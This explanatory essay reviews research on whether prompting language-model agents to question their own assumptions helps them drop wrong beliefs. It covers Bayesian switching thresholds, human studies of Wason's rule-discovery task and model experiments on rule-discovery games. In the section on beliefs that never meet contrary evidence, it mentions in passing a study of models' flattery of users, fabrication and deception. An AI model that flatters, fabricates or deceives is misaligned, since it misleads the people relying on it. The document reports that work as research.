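# Does prompting language-model agents to challenge their own assumptions help them revise wrong beliefs?

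## What the question is and what is being compared

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and writes more text. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop. The model reads a description of its situation and writes an action, then a surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads at the next step. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Agents write software, operate websites and play games.

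As an agent works, it forms beliefs about how its surroundings work, and some of them are wrong or go out of date. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that in interactive tasks with a fixed number of moves, models often settle on an early idea and then have trouble revising it. One simple remedy is to add a line to the prompt (the text that tells the model what to do) asking the agent to question its current assumption. An agent without this line also sees the new evidence and may change its mind unaided, so the line helps only if agents that have it are better at revising wrong beliefs. The improvement must also be large enough to justify any extra steps and tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and any correct beliefs the agent discards.

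### A key, a chest and a new lock

In a small invented game, an agent stands in a room with a locked chest, a key and a hammer. On ten visits it opens the chest with the key. The key jams about one turn in five, and then the game prints "Nothing happens." The hammer has no effect on this lock. Before the eleventh visit, someone replaces the lock with one that the key never opens but the hammer breaks. The game does not announce the change. The agent keeps turning the key, and each time the game prints the same "Nothing happens" that it printed when the key jammed.

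"The key opens the chest" is a *learned belief*, meaning a claim about how the environment works that the agent formed from its own experience and holds in its context or in written notes. The new lock is a *rule change*, an unannounced change in how the environment works that makes a previously correct belief wrong. An *entrenched belief* is a wrong learned belief that the agent keeps despite evidence that should have changed it. A long run of failures is such evidence, but one failed turn is not, because keys sometimes jam.

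Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a very similar game, with the same one-in-five rate of bad luck. They give everyday examples of the problem. A coding agent's call to a library function fails, perhaps because of a typo or because a new version of the library changed the interface. A web agent clicks where a button used to be. An assistant acts on a stored fact about a user who has since moved. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, test a rule change directly. In each run of 40 episodes in a grid world, the key that opens a door changes without warning after episode 20.

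*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) looked for entrenchment in models that propose batches of candidates to test, and ruled it out there from the way their beliefs changed with new data, so entrenchment should not be assumed to be the norm. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses "belief entrenchment" in a second sense, to mean a systematic tendency to update towards existing leanings whatever the evidence. This is a statistical property of many answers together, so an agent can be stuck on one chest without having that general tendency.

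### Where the belief sits

Most agents have no readable list of beliefs. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design, in which every past action and observation is added to one growing history and the model works out the state of the world afresh at each step. That history is part of the *context*, the text the model receives as input. In the chest example, it contains ten successful openings, a few jams, and then the recent failures.

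A belief may also appear in the reasoning that the model writes before it acts ("the key must have jammed again") or in its notes. Long tasks outgrow the context, so developers have the model summarise its history and start again from the summary, or keep a file outside the context and read it back later. Anthropic describes both practices. Notes can make a belief look more certain than the evidence for it. For example, a model that has seen a key open a chest ten times and jam three times may write only "the key opens the chest", leaving out the jams that a later reader would need to judge a new failure. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) describes a prompt that turned incomplete evidence into a definitive rule in this way, and suggests linking each stored rule to the interactions behind it. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on its model family, describes a severe case in a model playing Pokémon.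 Once false statements about the game had entered its goals and summaries, they could take a very long time to undo, and the model became fixated on goals it could not reach.

The belief is mostly implicit, so researchers have to infer it, and different methods can give different answers. They can ask the model, infer the belief from its choices, or train a small classifier (a probe) to decode it from the model's internal activity. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used probes in games with hidden information and found that the decoded beliefs were generally more accurate than the ones the models stated. They add that "belief" in this sense need not match what philosophers mean by the word, and the same caution applies to the agent at the chest.

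### Four ways to handle the failed key

Suppose the key has just failed twice on the eleventh visit. *Plain revision* is the comparison condition. The agent sees the new evidence and may update its belief, with no instruction to doubt it. Its prompt contains only the task:

> Open the chest. You have a key and a hammer. Choose your next action.

Both failed attempts with the key are in the agent's context. It may try the key a third time and then pick up the hammer, or it may try the key nine more times. Nothing in this condition causes the agent to keep trying the key, and a capable model may do well in it.

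A *challenge prompt* is an instruction to question the current hypothesis, consider alternatives or look for evidence against it:

> Before you act, state what you believe opens this chest. Give one reason why that might be wrong and one other explanation for what you just saw.

An agent told to challenge its assumptions may write that someone could have replaced the lock, and then switch from the key to the hammer. It may also write this and try the key again. If the lock has only jammed, the same instruction may lead the agent to switch to the hammer unnecessarily.

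A *general self-critique prompt* asks the agent to review or reflect on its work and names no particular hypothesis:

> Review your progress so far. Note any mistakes and say how you could do better.

Here the agent has to find the faulty belief by itself. It might do so, or it might just as easily conclude that it should turn the key more carefully. Reflexion, a well-known method of this kind, has the agent write reflections on its failures and keep them for the next attempt.

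A *required test* is a procedure that makes the agent, or the program around it, check a belief against an observation before relying on it:

> Write down what you expect to see if your rule about this chest holds. Act, then compare. After two failures in a row, try the other tool before you use the key again.

The program running the agent can enforce the last sentence by blocking a third turn of the key. In the Estimate-Verify-Update procedure of Wang and colleagues, the agent predicts the outcome of its action, compares the prediction with what it observed, and revises its belief to fit the result. The model still writes the comparison itself, so it can misinterpret the result. *EvoBelief*, by Wang and colleagues, uses a stricter method that stores each rule as a condition, an action and an expected result, and lets a rule guide behaviour only after independent checks have supported it.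 Testing uses up moves, however, and *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026), which has agents query their environment to correct outdated beliefs, treats the trade-off between gathering evidence and continuing the task as a central difficulty.

### What a prompt could change

When an agent has to open a chest with a new lock, an instruction to challenge its assumptions could affect which evidence it gathers, how it interprets that evidence, or whether it acts on its new belief.

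The first step is gathering evidence. An *incompatible test* is a test case that should fail if the agent's current hypothesis is true. If an agent thinks only the key opens the chest, hitting the chest with a hammer is an incompatible test and turning the key is a compatible one. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven models guess a hidden rule about triples of numbers by proposing further triples, and found that the models often proposed triples that fitted their current guess. Two challenge prompts in that study directly target the choice of test. "Think-in-Opposites" tells the model to take a property of its last triple and build a new triple that is opposite in that respect. "Dual-Goal" tells it to look for two rules at once, the hidden one and its complement. But as Jhaveri and colleagues note, a compatible test can also refute a belief. In the chest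 example, the plainest evidence against the key would be the key failing again. A prompt that raises the share of incompatible tests therefore changes the agent's behaviour but does not necessarily improve its beliefs.

Agents can misread evidence even when it is in plain view. Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases from a simulated household in which an agent's next thought ignored what it had just observed, such as a knife on the table in front of it. They asked the model yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the key currently in the box?", before the action, after the action, and after the result came in. On average, the agents had no strong view at first, became confident in a wrong expectation after acting, and barely changed it when the observation contradicted it. Adding a correct description of the situation to the history raised their success rate. Because the researchers selected cases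 of neglect, the results show how this failure develops, but not how often it happens.

An agent may also fail to act on a correct belief. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows three cases from a grid world with a key and a locked door. In each, the model correctly reports, when asked separately, that a direction is blocked, yet chooses that direction. Three cases are weak evidence on their own, but *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) provides more data from a simulated 26-week job managing an importer's stock. Four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5) named 84 to 88 percent of the hidden problems, typically within a week of their start. Two of the four still ended with worse scores than a simple ordering rule that ignored every symptom. When an agent has already identified the problem, prompting it to challenge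 its assumptions targets an error it has not made.

### Four outcomes, and why escapes alone mislead

An agent can keep or drop a belief, and the belief can be wrong or correct. An *escape* is replacing a wrong belief with a correct one. Replacing "the key opens the chest" with "nothing opens the chest" does not count, because the new belief is also wrong. A *false abandonment* is giving up a correct belief without good evidence. The table shows the four outcomes with invented counts for 100 visits: 20 with the new lock, where the key has failed many times, and 80 with the old lock, where it has jammed once.

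| Lock and belief | What the agent does | Plain revision | Challenge prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lock, belief wrong | Drops it for the correct one (escape) | 10 | 18 |
| New lock, belief wrong | Keeps it (entrenched belief) | 10 | 2 |
| Old lock, belief correct | Drops it after one jam (false abandonment) | 4 | 24 |
| Old lock, belief correct | Keeps it | 76 | 56 |

A study that ran only the visits with a new lock would report that the challenge prompt raised the escape rate from 50 to 90 percent. Over all 100 visits, however, the agent ends with the right belief 86 times under plain revision and 74 times under the challenge prompt. If the rates stay the same but 80 of the locks are new and 20 are old, plain revision gets 59 right and the challenge prompt 86. An agent that dropped every belief at the first unexpected result would escape every time, so the escape rate alone cannot show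 whether the prompt is worth using. That also depends on how often rules really change and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the nearest published match to this scheme. It defines a "Failed Update" as a case where the evidence changes which hypotheses remain possible and the model does not arrive at the new set. A "Failed Stay" is a case where the correct set has not changed but the model's answer departs from it. This is somewhat broader than false abandonment, because any departure counts. The paper also tests a prompt instructing models to track the valid evidence and re-evaluate every candidate against it. With this prompt, the older Qwen2.5-7B's failed stays on a rule-discovery task fell from 99 to 79 percent, and its failed updates fell from 98 to 80 percent. The stronger Qwen3.5-9B's failed stays rose from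 47 to 49 percent, and its failed updates rose from 60 to 69 percent. The rates are high partly because a case counts as failed if any of three repeated runs fails.

### What a fair comparison needs

The model and the evidence both have to be the same in every condition, and the evidence is harder to hold constant. Deb and Krishnan fix every hidden event and noisy reading before a run begins, and their reference policy receives exactly the observations that the agent receives. In the chest example, every agent would face the same fixed schedule of jams and lock changes. But a challenge prompt may work by making the agent look elsewhere, and then the two agents' observations diverge. A researcher can give both agents the same scripted history, as Xu and colleagues do, which tests how they interpret evidence but not how they gather it. Or the agents can act freely in identical worlds, which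 includes gathering but makes it hard to tell which link the prompt changed.

Comparisons should give each method the same budget, because prompting an agent to question its assumptions makes it generate more text. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) notes that an answer followed by three rounds of self-criticism and rewriting takes seven calls to the model instead of one, and that the extra computation raises accuracy by itself. Mirzaei therefore compared each method with asking the question several times, using the same number of generated tokens, and taking the most common answer. None of the methods reliably beat this baseline. The study used small models and mathematics tasks, so its result can't be assumed to hold for agents, but tests of agents need the same accounting. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) also calls for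 it in tests of self-reflection. For agents, the budget has to include moves as well as tokens, because a plain-revision agent with two spare moves might have tried the hammer.

Even at equal cost, a gain may come from the form of the added text. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) put vocabulary hints in front of English test questions for a very small French model, and scores rose by 2.33 points. Unrelated statements in the same format raised them by 2.60. Hence the need for a control prompt of similar length and shape that contains no doubt. For the chest it could read:

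> Before you act, state which room you are in. Give one detail you noticed and one other object that the room might contain.

İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, sets a two-step rule for prompts meant to help a model repair failed code. The prompt must beat no intervention, and then a placebo with the same structure but no useful content. On 40 hard programming tasks, with four attempts each, the placebo led to 12 provisional successes and the real error information to 10. İşcan does not take this as proof that the two are equal, and the models were tiny by current standards. An earlier stage of the same research, closer to the present question, tested a prompt modelled on Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which inquiry advances by trying to refute conjectures. İşcan attributed the gain from that prompt to its structure, not its Popperian vocabulary.

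Researchers also need to check that the agent followed the instruction. Mirzaei found that one self-correcting method never triggered a retry on the smallest model, because the model rated all its own answers correct. Final scores alone would not have shown this. For a challenge prompt, researchers need to check whether the agent named another explanation at all, and whether its next action was related to that explanation.

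## When doubting a belief should help, in theory and in human experiments

### How many failures should change an agent's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the number of times the key should fail before an agent switches to the hammer. For two hypotheses, that the rule has changed or that it still holds, the formula is

> odds of change after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if changed) ÷ P(evidence if unchanged)

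The numbers for the chest come from a game by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues. In one version, 5 percent of locks have changed, so the odds that a lock has changed start at 1 to 19. The key always fails in a changed lock and fails one time in five in an unchanged one, so each failure multiplies those odds by 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5.

Suppose the agent has one attempt left and must choose between the hammer and the key. If *p* is the chance that the lock has changed, the hammer works with probability *p* and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − *p*). The hammer is the better choice when *p* is above 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.44. This threshold is below one half because the key might jam even in the old lock.

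| Failures so far | Chance the lock has changed | Chance the key works next | Chance the hammer works next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 76% | 5% |
| 1 | 21% | 63% | 21% |
| 2 | 57% | 35% | 57% |
| 3 | 87% | 11% | 87% |

So the ideal agent turns the key twice and then picks up the hammer. If 30 percent of locks change instead, one failure raises the chance that the lock has changed to 68 percent, and the agent should switch at once. If 5 percent change but the key jams half the time, each failure only doubles the odds, and the agent should wait for a fourth. Multiplying the odds after each failure assumes that jams are independent from one try to the next. A coding agent that repeats a call with the same typo will fail every time, whether or not the library has changed, so it learns nothing about the library from the repeats.

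A challenge prompt would not help an agent that reasoned this way, because the prompt contains no evidence about the lock. It can help only by bringing a less than ideal agent closer to this calculation, and such agents can switch too early or too late. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 9 million games by a player that switched in proportion to its belief. The models assigned the hammer 22 percent probability after one failure and 56 percent after two, while the best policy assigns it 0 and then 100 percent. A prompt that only made the models more likely to switch would improve their choice after two failures but worsen it after one.

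### When a challenge prompt pays

Let *q* be the chance that the agent's belief is wrong when the prompt arrives. The expected gain from the prompt, compared with plain revision, is

> *q* × (rise in escapes) × (value of an escape) − (1 − *q*) × (rise in false abandonments) × (loss from one) − (cost of the prompt)

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the prompt raises the escape rate from 0.30 to 0.50 and the false-abandonment rate from 0.02 to 0.10. If an escape adds 1, a false abandonment subtracts 1, and the extra tokens and moves subtract 0.02, the net gain is 0.20*q* − 0.08(1 − *q*) − 0.02, or 0.28*q* − 0.10, which reaches zero at *q* of about 0.36. The prompt therefore does harm unless the belief is wrong more than about a third of the time, even though it raises the escape rate by far more than the false-abandonment rate.

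Assuming for simplicity that those rates apply at every stage, the prompt in the chest example would lose 0.09 before any failure and 0.04 after one, but gain 0.06 after two failures and 0.14 after three. A line in an agent's standing instructions applies at every step, including those where its beliefs are working well. If the program instead inserts the line only after a second failure, the agent reads it when *q* is high.

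The break-even point also depends on the other terms. It rises to 0.59 if a false abandonment loses 3 instead of 1, and falls to 0.29 if running the prompt loses nothing. If the gain from more escapes is smaller than the loss from running the prompt, the prompt isn't worth using at any value of *q*. A developer rarely knows *q*, and would have to estimate it from how often the environment changes and how accurate the agent's recent predictions have been.

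### Which tests can refute a belief

How much escapes rise depends partly on whether the agent's tests can expose its mistake. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the triple 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing their own triples. The experimenter told them whether each triple fitted. The rule was any three increasing numbers. As Jhaveri and colleagues recount, 6 of the 29 participants named it at their first announcement and 21 found it eventually. Those who were right the first time had averaged 1.79 incompatible tests for each compatible one, against 0.24 for the rest. This is a correlation, and the successful participants may have differed in other ways.

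Someone who guesses "increasing by 2" and tries 6-8-10 will hear "yes", as they will for every triple that fits the guess, because all such triples increase. Only a triple that breaks the guess, such as 2-4-7, can show that it is too narrow. Many psychologists concluded that people should test cases they expect to fail. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) objected that this conclusion depends on Wason's choice of rule. The table keeps the guess "increasing by 2" and varies the true rule.

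| True rule | How the guess relates to it | Can a compatible test refute the guess? | Can an incompatible test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | Never | Yes (2-4-7) |
| Three even numbers | Overlaps | Yes (1-3-5) | Yes (4-6-2) |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | Yes (1-3-5) | Never |
| A rule sharing no triples with the guess | Entirely wrong | Always | Sometimes |
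| Increasing by 2 | Correct | Never | Never |

A person investigating a question doesn't know which row applies, but Klayman and Ha show that it's still possible to tell which kind of test is more likely to refute a wrong guess. In one of their examples, an astronomer has a theory about which stars have planets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 stars have planets and that the theory selects 100 stars, 60 of which have them. Checking a star the theory selects has a 40 percent chance of refuting it, while checking a star it rules out has about a 4 percent chance (40 in 900). In general, when the guess covers about as many cases as the true rule, compatible tests are more likely to refute it if the predicted property is present in fewer than half of all cases. Klayman and Ha think most real questions are like this. Wason's task is an exception because the usual guess is far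 narrower than the rule.

The chest with a new lock belongs in the fourth row, because trying the key is enough to produce the contrary evidence. Trying the hammer is worth a move because it might be the replacement, which the agent also needs to escape. A prompt that always sends the agent looking for incompatible tests could waste moves in one environment and be essential in another.

### Beliefs that never meet contrary evidence

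A belief in the first row of the table is harder to correct when the agent also has a task to complete. Suppose an agent touches a red door just as its game ends for an unrelated reason, and concludes that red doors end the game. It then avoids red doors, so every later success is consistent with the belief. Plain revision can't correct the belief, however well the agent reasons, because the agent never sees evidence against it.

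Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, give this kind of loop a mathematical form that they take from economic theory. Their agent has a set of world models that it is able to represent, and it comes to favour the one that best fits its data. They measure the misfit of a model as

> sum over all actions of (how often the agent takes the action) × (how far the model's predictions for that action are from what really happens)

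The distance in the second bracket is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. An action the agent never takes has a weight of zero, so a model can be badly wrong about it without penalty. The agent then picks the action that looks best under its favoured model. If the same model still fits best given the data from that action, the agent keeps both the model and the action, and the result is a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

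Xu, Qu and colleagues mainly study misspecification, where none of the models that the agent can represent matches reality. Such an agent could doubt its favourite model, compare it fairly with every rival it has, and still be wrong. To help, a challenge prompt would have to get the agent to think of a new model. The agent with the red door is better off, since touching the door once would show whether its belief is right. The experiments in *Epistemic Traps* cover flattery of users, fabrication and deception in six families of language models. They don't test learned beliefs about an environment, so the argument about those beliefs rests on the mathematics.

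An agent can also receive evidence without its beliefs getting closer to the truth. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) study agents that must ask questions to solve a puzzle. They measure an agent's distance from the truth as −log *b*, where *b* is the probability it gives the true answer. The distance is 0 for an agent that is certain of the truth, about 0.7 for one that gives it 50 percent, and 3.0 for one that gives it 5 percent. They assume that, beyond some point, the agent's errors in updating grow at least in proportion to this distance, and prove that the expected distance then stops shrinking past a certain threshold. They call the states beyond the threshold a *belief-trap region* and associate it with redundant questions and repeated actions. When they checked the assumption on one task with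 two Qwen-2.5 models, update errors did grow with distance. However, their proof holds the true answer fixed throughout an episode, so it doesn't cover a lock that changes halfway through.

A challenge prompt is more likely to help with the red door than in a belief-trap region. The agent that avoids the door lacks an observation, and the prompt works if it leads the agent to make one. In a belief-trap region, the model that misread the evidence also answers the challenge, so its doubts may be no more accurate than its beliefs. Instead of prompting, Zou and colleagues change the training. They end practice runs once the agent stalls, so that it doesn't learn from the useless final stretch, and report gains of up to 30 points.

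### Human experiments with instructions to doubt

*Considering the opposite a corrective strategy for social judgement* (Lord, Preston and Lepper, 1984) reports two experiments, with 150 participants, that tested two ways of asking people to be less biased. In the better-known experiment, described in *How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017), people with strong views for or against the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. The researchers asked some to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror, and others to consider at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had "produced results on the other side of the issue".

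The appeal to be fair had no effect, and each side still thought the evidence supported its view. People who considered the opposite no longer gave higher ratings to studies that agreed with them, and their views did not become more extreme. Stafford concludes that people were already willing to be fair but lacked a method. That is encouraging for challenge prompts that name a specific mental step, but less so for general self-critique prompts. However, everyone read the same studies, so the experiment tested how people interpret evidence, not how they look for it. It also had no correct answer, and less biased readers are not necessarily closer to the truth.

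The false-abandonment term in the formula depends on how the instruction works. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review, describes two possible mechanisms. People who think of an opposing possibility may settle on a view between it and their original one, or they may feel less certain and move to a more moderate answer. Either would help someone who is confidently wrong and hurt someone who is confidently right. The effect can also be modest. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people rated a supplier after seeing a high initial figure, which tends to raise later ratings. Considering the opposite lowered some ratings by about a third of a standard deviation and left others unchanged. The stated likelihood of using the supplier again fell from 73.5 to 68.2 percent.

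Wason's task allows a closer comparison with agents, because people choose their own tests and the answer is either right or wrong. The simplest challenge is to tell people to try to prove themselves wrong. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) reports that Michael Gorman and colleagues found in the 1980s that this instruction helped in a rule-discovery card game. It did not help in the original version of Wason's number task, but it did in a variant with two rules.

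That variant, the Dual-Goal task, is one of the most successful interventions. The experimenter calls the hidden rule DAX and its complement MED, and asks people to find both. A "no" is then an example of MED, which the person is also trying to describe. Ball and Gale (2006), in *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 task*, report that about 20 percent of people succeed in the standard task and over 60 percent succeed with two goals. The benefit remained when they replaced the invented names with "fits" and "does not fit".

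Klayman and Ha report that people in the original Dual-Goal experiment used even fewer incompatible tests than usual. Instead of trying to refute their first guess, they treated DAX and MED as separate hypotheses, and looking for examples of each led them to the triples they needed. Later work by Gale and Ball, summarised by Branchini and colleagues, shows that success also depends heavily on which example of MED the experimenter offers. About 75 percent of people found the DAX rule when given 6-4-2, compared with about 34 percent for 9-8-1 and about 20 percent for 4-4-4. Of the three, only 6-4-2 differs from 2-4-6 in direction alone, and the rule is about direction. An experimenter who knows the answer can choose such an example, but someone writing a prompt for an agent in an unfamiliar environment usually can't.

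Training in opposites avoids that problem by giving people a procedure. In *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process*, Branchini, Burro and Bianchi (2023) gave 120 people the standard task, half of them after a short lesson. The lesson used shapes to avoid giving hints about numbers. People learned that if three shapes that fit a rule all have straight sides, they can try three with curved sides. If those also fit, straightness is irrelevant, and they move on to the next property. Of the people who had the lesson, 78 percent found the rule, against 37 percent of those who didn't. Twenty-seven of the 60 people with the lesson were right the first time they announced a rule, compared with 3 of the 60 without it. Those who had the lesson took longer to reach the solution. Of this group, 95 percent tried a descending triple at some point, compared with 60 percent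 of the others.

The lesson also made people list properties one at a time, which might have helped by itself. The 2025 study therefore added a group who listed the properties of 2-4-6 and built their triples from those, with no mention of opposites. Their success rate was 38 percent, no better than with no lesson. A test of a challenge prompt needs this sort of placebo, although this one was not quite neutral. Building triples from the listed properties steers people towards compatible tests, and this group tried odd numbers less often than people who had no instructions. The 2025 study should not count as a second confirmation of the main result, because its rates for the other two groups match those of 2023 to the second decimal place and it may include the same participants.

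The procedure also suits this rule because "increasing" has an obvious opposite, and trying it reveals the answer. Branchini and colleagues say the method is less useful for other hypotheses, such as that the numbers come from the Fibonacci series, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Similarly, looking for the opposite of a key would not lead an agent to a hammer.

### What does not carry over to language models

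Doubt carries little risk in Wason's task because nearly everyone's first idea is wrong. This puts *q* close to 1, so the false-abandonment term in the formula is almost zero. The success rates therefore can't show how many people would have abandoned a correct rule after the same lesson. By contrast, an agent that has opened a chest with the same key on ten visits starts with a belief that is probably right.

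People in these experiments also had help that an agent often lacks. The experimenter's answers were always accurate, the rule stayed the same, and each triple took little time to test. In the studies by Branchini and colleagues, an experimenter told people when the rule they announced was wrong and gave them two more chances. Being told this is strong outside evidence against a belief, and an agent whose key has jammed doesn't get it.

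The instructions given to language models differ from those given to people. Branchini's participants heard a worked example, then wrote down a property of 2-4-6 and the opposite of that property. The version that Jhaveri and colleagues wrote for language models asks for the opposite of a property of the model's *last* triple, so the starting point changes with every test. Even identical instructions might affect models and people differently, because the human experiments don't establish why a model keeps a wrong belief. Stafford suggests that people have a blind spot for ways the world could differ from their first assumption. A model may be able to list many alternatives on request and still act on its first assumption. It may also have read about the 2-4-6 task, including the answer, so a fair test needs rules that it hasn't seen.

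## Experiments on rule-discovery games

Jhaveri and colleagues assembled a new set of rules for Wason's game, so that a model can't win by remembering the answer to 2-4-6. They tested models with a baseline prompt, which amounts to plain revision, and with two challenge prompts. The challenge prompts raised the average rate of rule discovery from 42 to 56 percent among models that reason at length before they answer. For models that answer at once, one challenge prompt helped a little and the other made performance worse.

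### How the game works

Each episode starts with three whole numbers that fit a hidden rule. The model guesses the rule in one short sentence and proposes a new triple, and the program reports whether the triple fits. This cycle repeats 45 times. The program never indicates whether the guessed rule is right, and the episode continues even after a correct guess.

The test set has 16 rules in four groups of four, and every starting triple fits all four rules in its group. For example, the numbers in −9, 55, −71 are all odd, the largest is in the middle, the signs are mixed, and at least one number is a multiple of three. Each triple is used in four episodes, with a different one of its four rules hidden each time. Each group has five triples, which makes 80 episodes in total.

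Eight models played in eleven settings, because three Qwen3 models played both with and without thinking mode. In thinking mode, the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before its answer. Six of the settings used it. The program deleted the reasoning after each turn, so the model carried forward only its guesses, its tests and the replies.

A language model turned each guess into a small Python function, and the program ran the next triple through it. The test counted as compatible with the guess if the function returned "true", and as incompatible otherwise. The researchers then divided the number of incompatible tests by the number of compatible ones, counting only tests up to the first correct guess. A ratio of 0.25 means one incompatible test for every four compatible ones.

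The paper's example transcripts start from 12, −36, −36, and the hidden rule is that all the numbers are even.

| Prompt | Current guess | Triple tested | Kind of test | Fits the hidden rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Second and third numbers are equal | 2, 4, 4 | Compatible | Yes |
| Baseline | Second and third numbers are equal | 4, 6, 6 | Compatible | Yes |
| Dual-Goal | Second and third numbers are equal | 2, 4, 6 | Incompatible | Yes |
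| Dual-Goal | All three numbers are even | 2, 4, 5 | Incompatible | No |

With the baseline prompt, the model gets two answers that agree with its guess and ends with the same guess. With Dual-Goal, it also tries a triple that breaks its guess because the last two numbers differ. That triple fits the hidden rule, which shows that the guess is wrong, and the model switches to the correct rule. It then tests a triple that breaks the new guess, and this one doesn't fit the hidden rule, as the new guess predicts.

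In the baseline transcript, the model has seen nothing that contradicts its wrong guess, so the guess is not yet an entrenched belief. The game mainly tests whether a prompt gets the model to look for contrary evidence, and is less informative about models that ignore contrary evidence they already have.

### What the two prompts ask for

Think-in-Opposites adds about 70 words to the baseline instructions. The model is instructed to reverse one feature of the example in each triple it tests. The reversed feature "is probably irrelevant" if the new triple fits the rule and "might be crucial" if it doesn't. The prompt ends with an instruction to "test triples that both confirm and contradict your current idea".

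Only that last line concerns doubt. The rest explains how to choose tests, and a model could follow those instructions while fully confident in its guess.

Dual-Goal changes the task by requiring the model to state two rules at every guess, one for triples that fit (DAX) and one for triples that don't (MED). The program also replies "DAX" or "MED" instead of "YES" or "NO". A gain could come from stating the second rule, from the new labels or from the longer answer, and the experiment doesn't separate these possible causes.

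Neither prompt is just an instruction to question an assumption. The appendices also contain no control prompt of similar length. A good control would resemble the property-listing placebo Branchini and colleagues used with people. As printed, the Think-in-Opposites prompt leaves out the baseline's reminder to base each guess on all previous tests, so it differs from the baseline by more than the added strategy.

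### Results with and without thinking mode

These averages come from the paper's results for each model.

| Settings | Baseline | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with thinking mode | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without thinking mode | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| All eleven | 32% | 41% | 37% |

The headline 56 percent is the mean of 55 and 57 percent. Across all eleven settings, the mean rises from 32 to 39 percent.

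With thinking mode, both prompts helped every model. The gains ranged from 5 points for Gemini-2.5-Pro, the strongest model in the study, to 24 points for Qwen3-14B with Dual-Goal. In statistical tests that compared matching episodes, the average gains were well beyond what chance would explain. However, the 80 episodes were built on only 16 rules, so they are a narrower sample than 80 episodes with different rules would be.

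A prompt about testing can't explain correct guesses made before any test. Subtracting those successes leaves thinking-mode success rates of 32 percent of episodes at baseline, 46 percent with Think-in-Opposites and 47 percent with Dual-Goal, so both prompts still show a gain.

The same subtraction lowers the results of the models without thinking mode even more. GPT-4o named the rule in nine of 80 baseline episodes, each time with its first guess, and its tests in the other 71 never led it to the rule. With Dual-Goal, the three Qwen3 models found a rule through testing in one of 240 episodes. These models had to answer in a fixed format of one or two lines and averaged between 6 and 24 tokens a turn, which left no room to name a feature and work out its opposite. They might do better if allowed to write a paragraph before each test, so these results don't show that challenge prompts fail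 on such models in general.

Dual-Goal's success also depends heavily on the kind of rule. Jhaveri and colleagues split the thinking-mode results into four categories. The results below are averages across the six models in each category.

| Kind of rule | Baseline | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign (such as "all positive") | 14% | 26% | 72% |
| Parity (such as "all odd") | 26% | 50% | 38% |
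| Ordering (such as "descending") | 31% | 46% | 45% |
| Number properties (such as "all prime") | 65% | 71% | 57% |

The sign rules make up only 15 of the 80 episodes but account for most of Dual-Goal's gain. Having to describe the triples that don't fit may draw a model's attention to negative numbers, which it would otherwise overlook when studying three positive ones. Dual-Goal did worse than the baseline on number properties, while Think-in-Opposites improved on the baseline in all four categories. A different mix of rules could therefore have reversed the ranking of the two prompts.

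### Do extra tokens explain the gain?

Both prompts usually made the models write more. The table gives the average tokens per turn in thinking mode, with the success rate in brackets.

| Model | Baseline | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,088 (21%) | 1,716 (36%) | 2,143 (40%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 1,179 (34%) | 1,332 (48%) | 1,192 (58%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,030 (41%) | 1,450 (61%) | 1,472 (60%) |
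| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 958 (35%) | 1,073 (46%) | 1,211 (50%) |
| QwQ-32B | 1,758 (50%) | 1,465 (59%) | 2,277 (58%) |

On average, Think-in-Opposites used 17 percent more tokens per turn than the baseline, and Dual-Goal used 38 percent more. The extra tokens add up over an episode because each of the 45 rounds has both a guess and a test. When Qwen3-8B never found the rule, it generated about 101,000 tokens with the baseline prompt, 163,000 with Think-in-Opposites and 215,000 with Dual-Goal.

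For Qwen3-8B, the extra computation could account for most of Dual-Goal's gain. Two baseline runs use about as many tokens as one Dual-Goal run. If each baseline run has a 21 percent chance of success and the runs are independent, at least one of the two succeeds 38 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for Dual-Goal. The 38 percent estimate is probably too high, because a rule that is hard in one run is often hard in the other.

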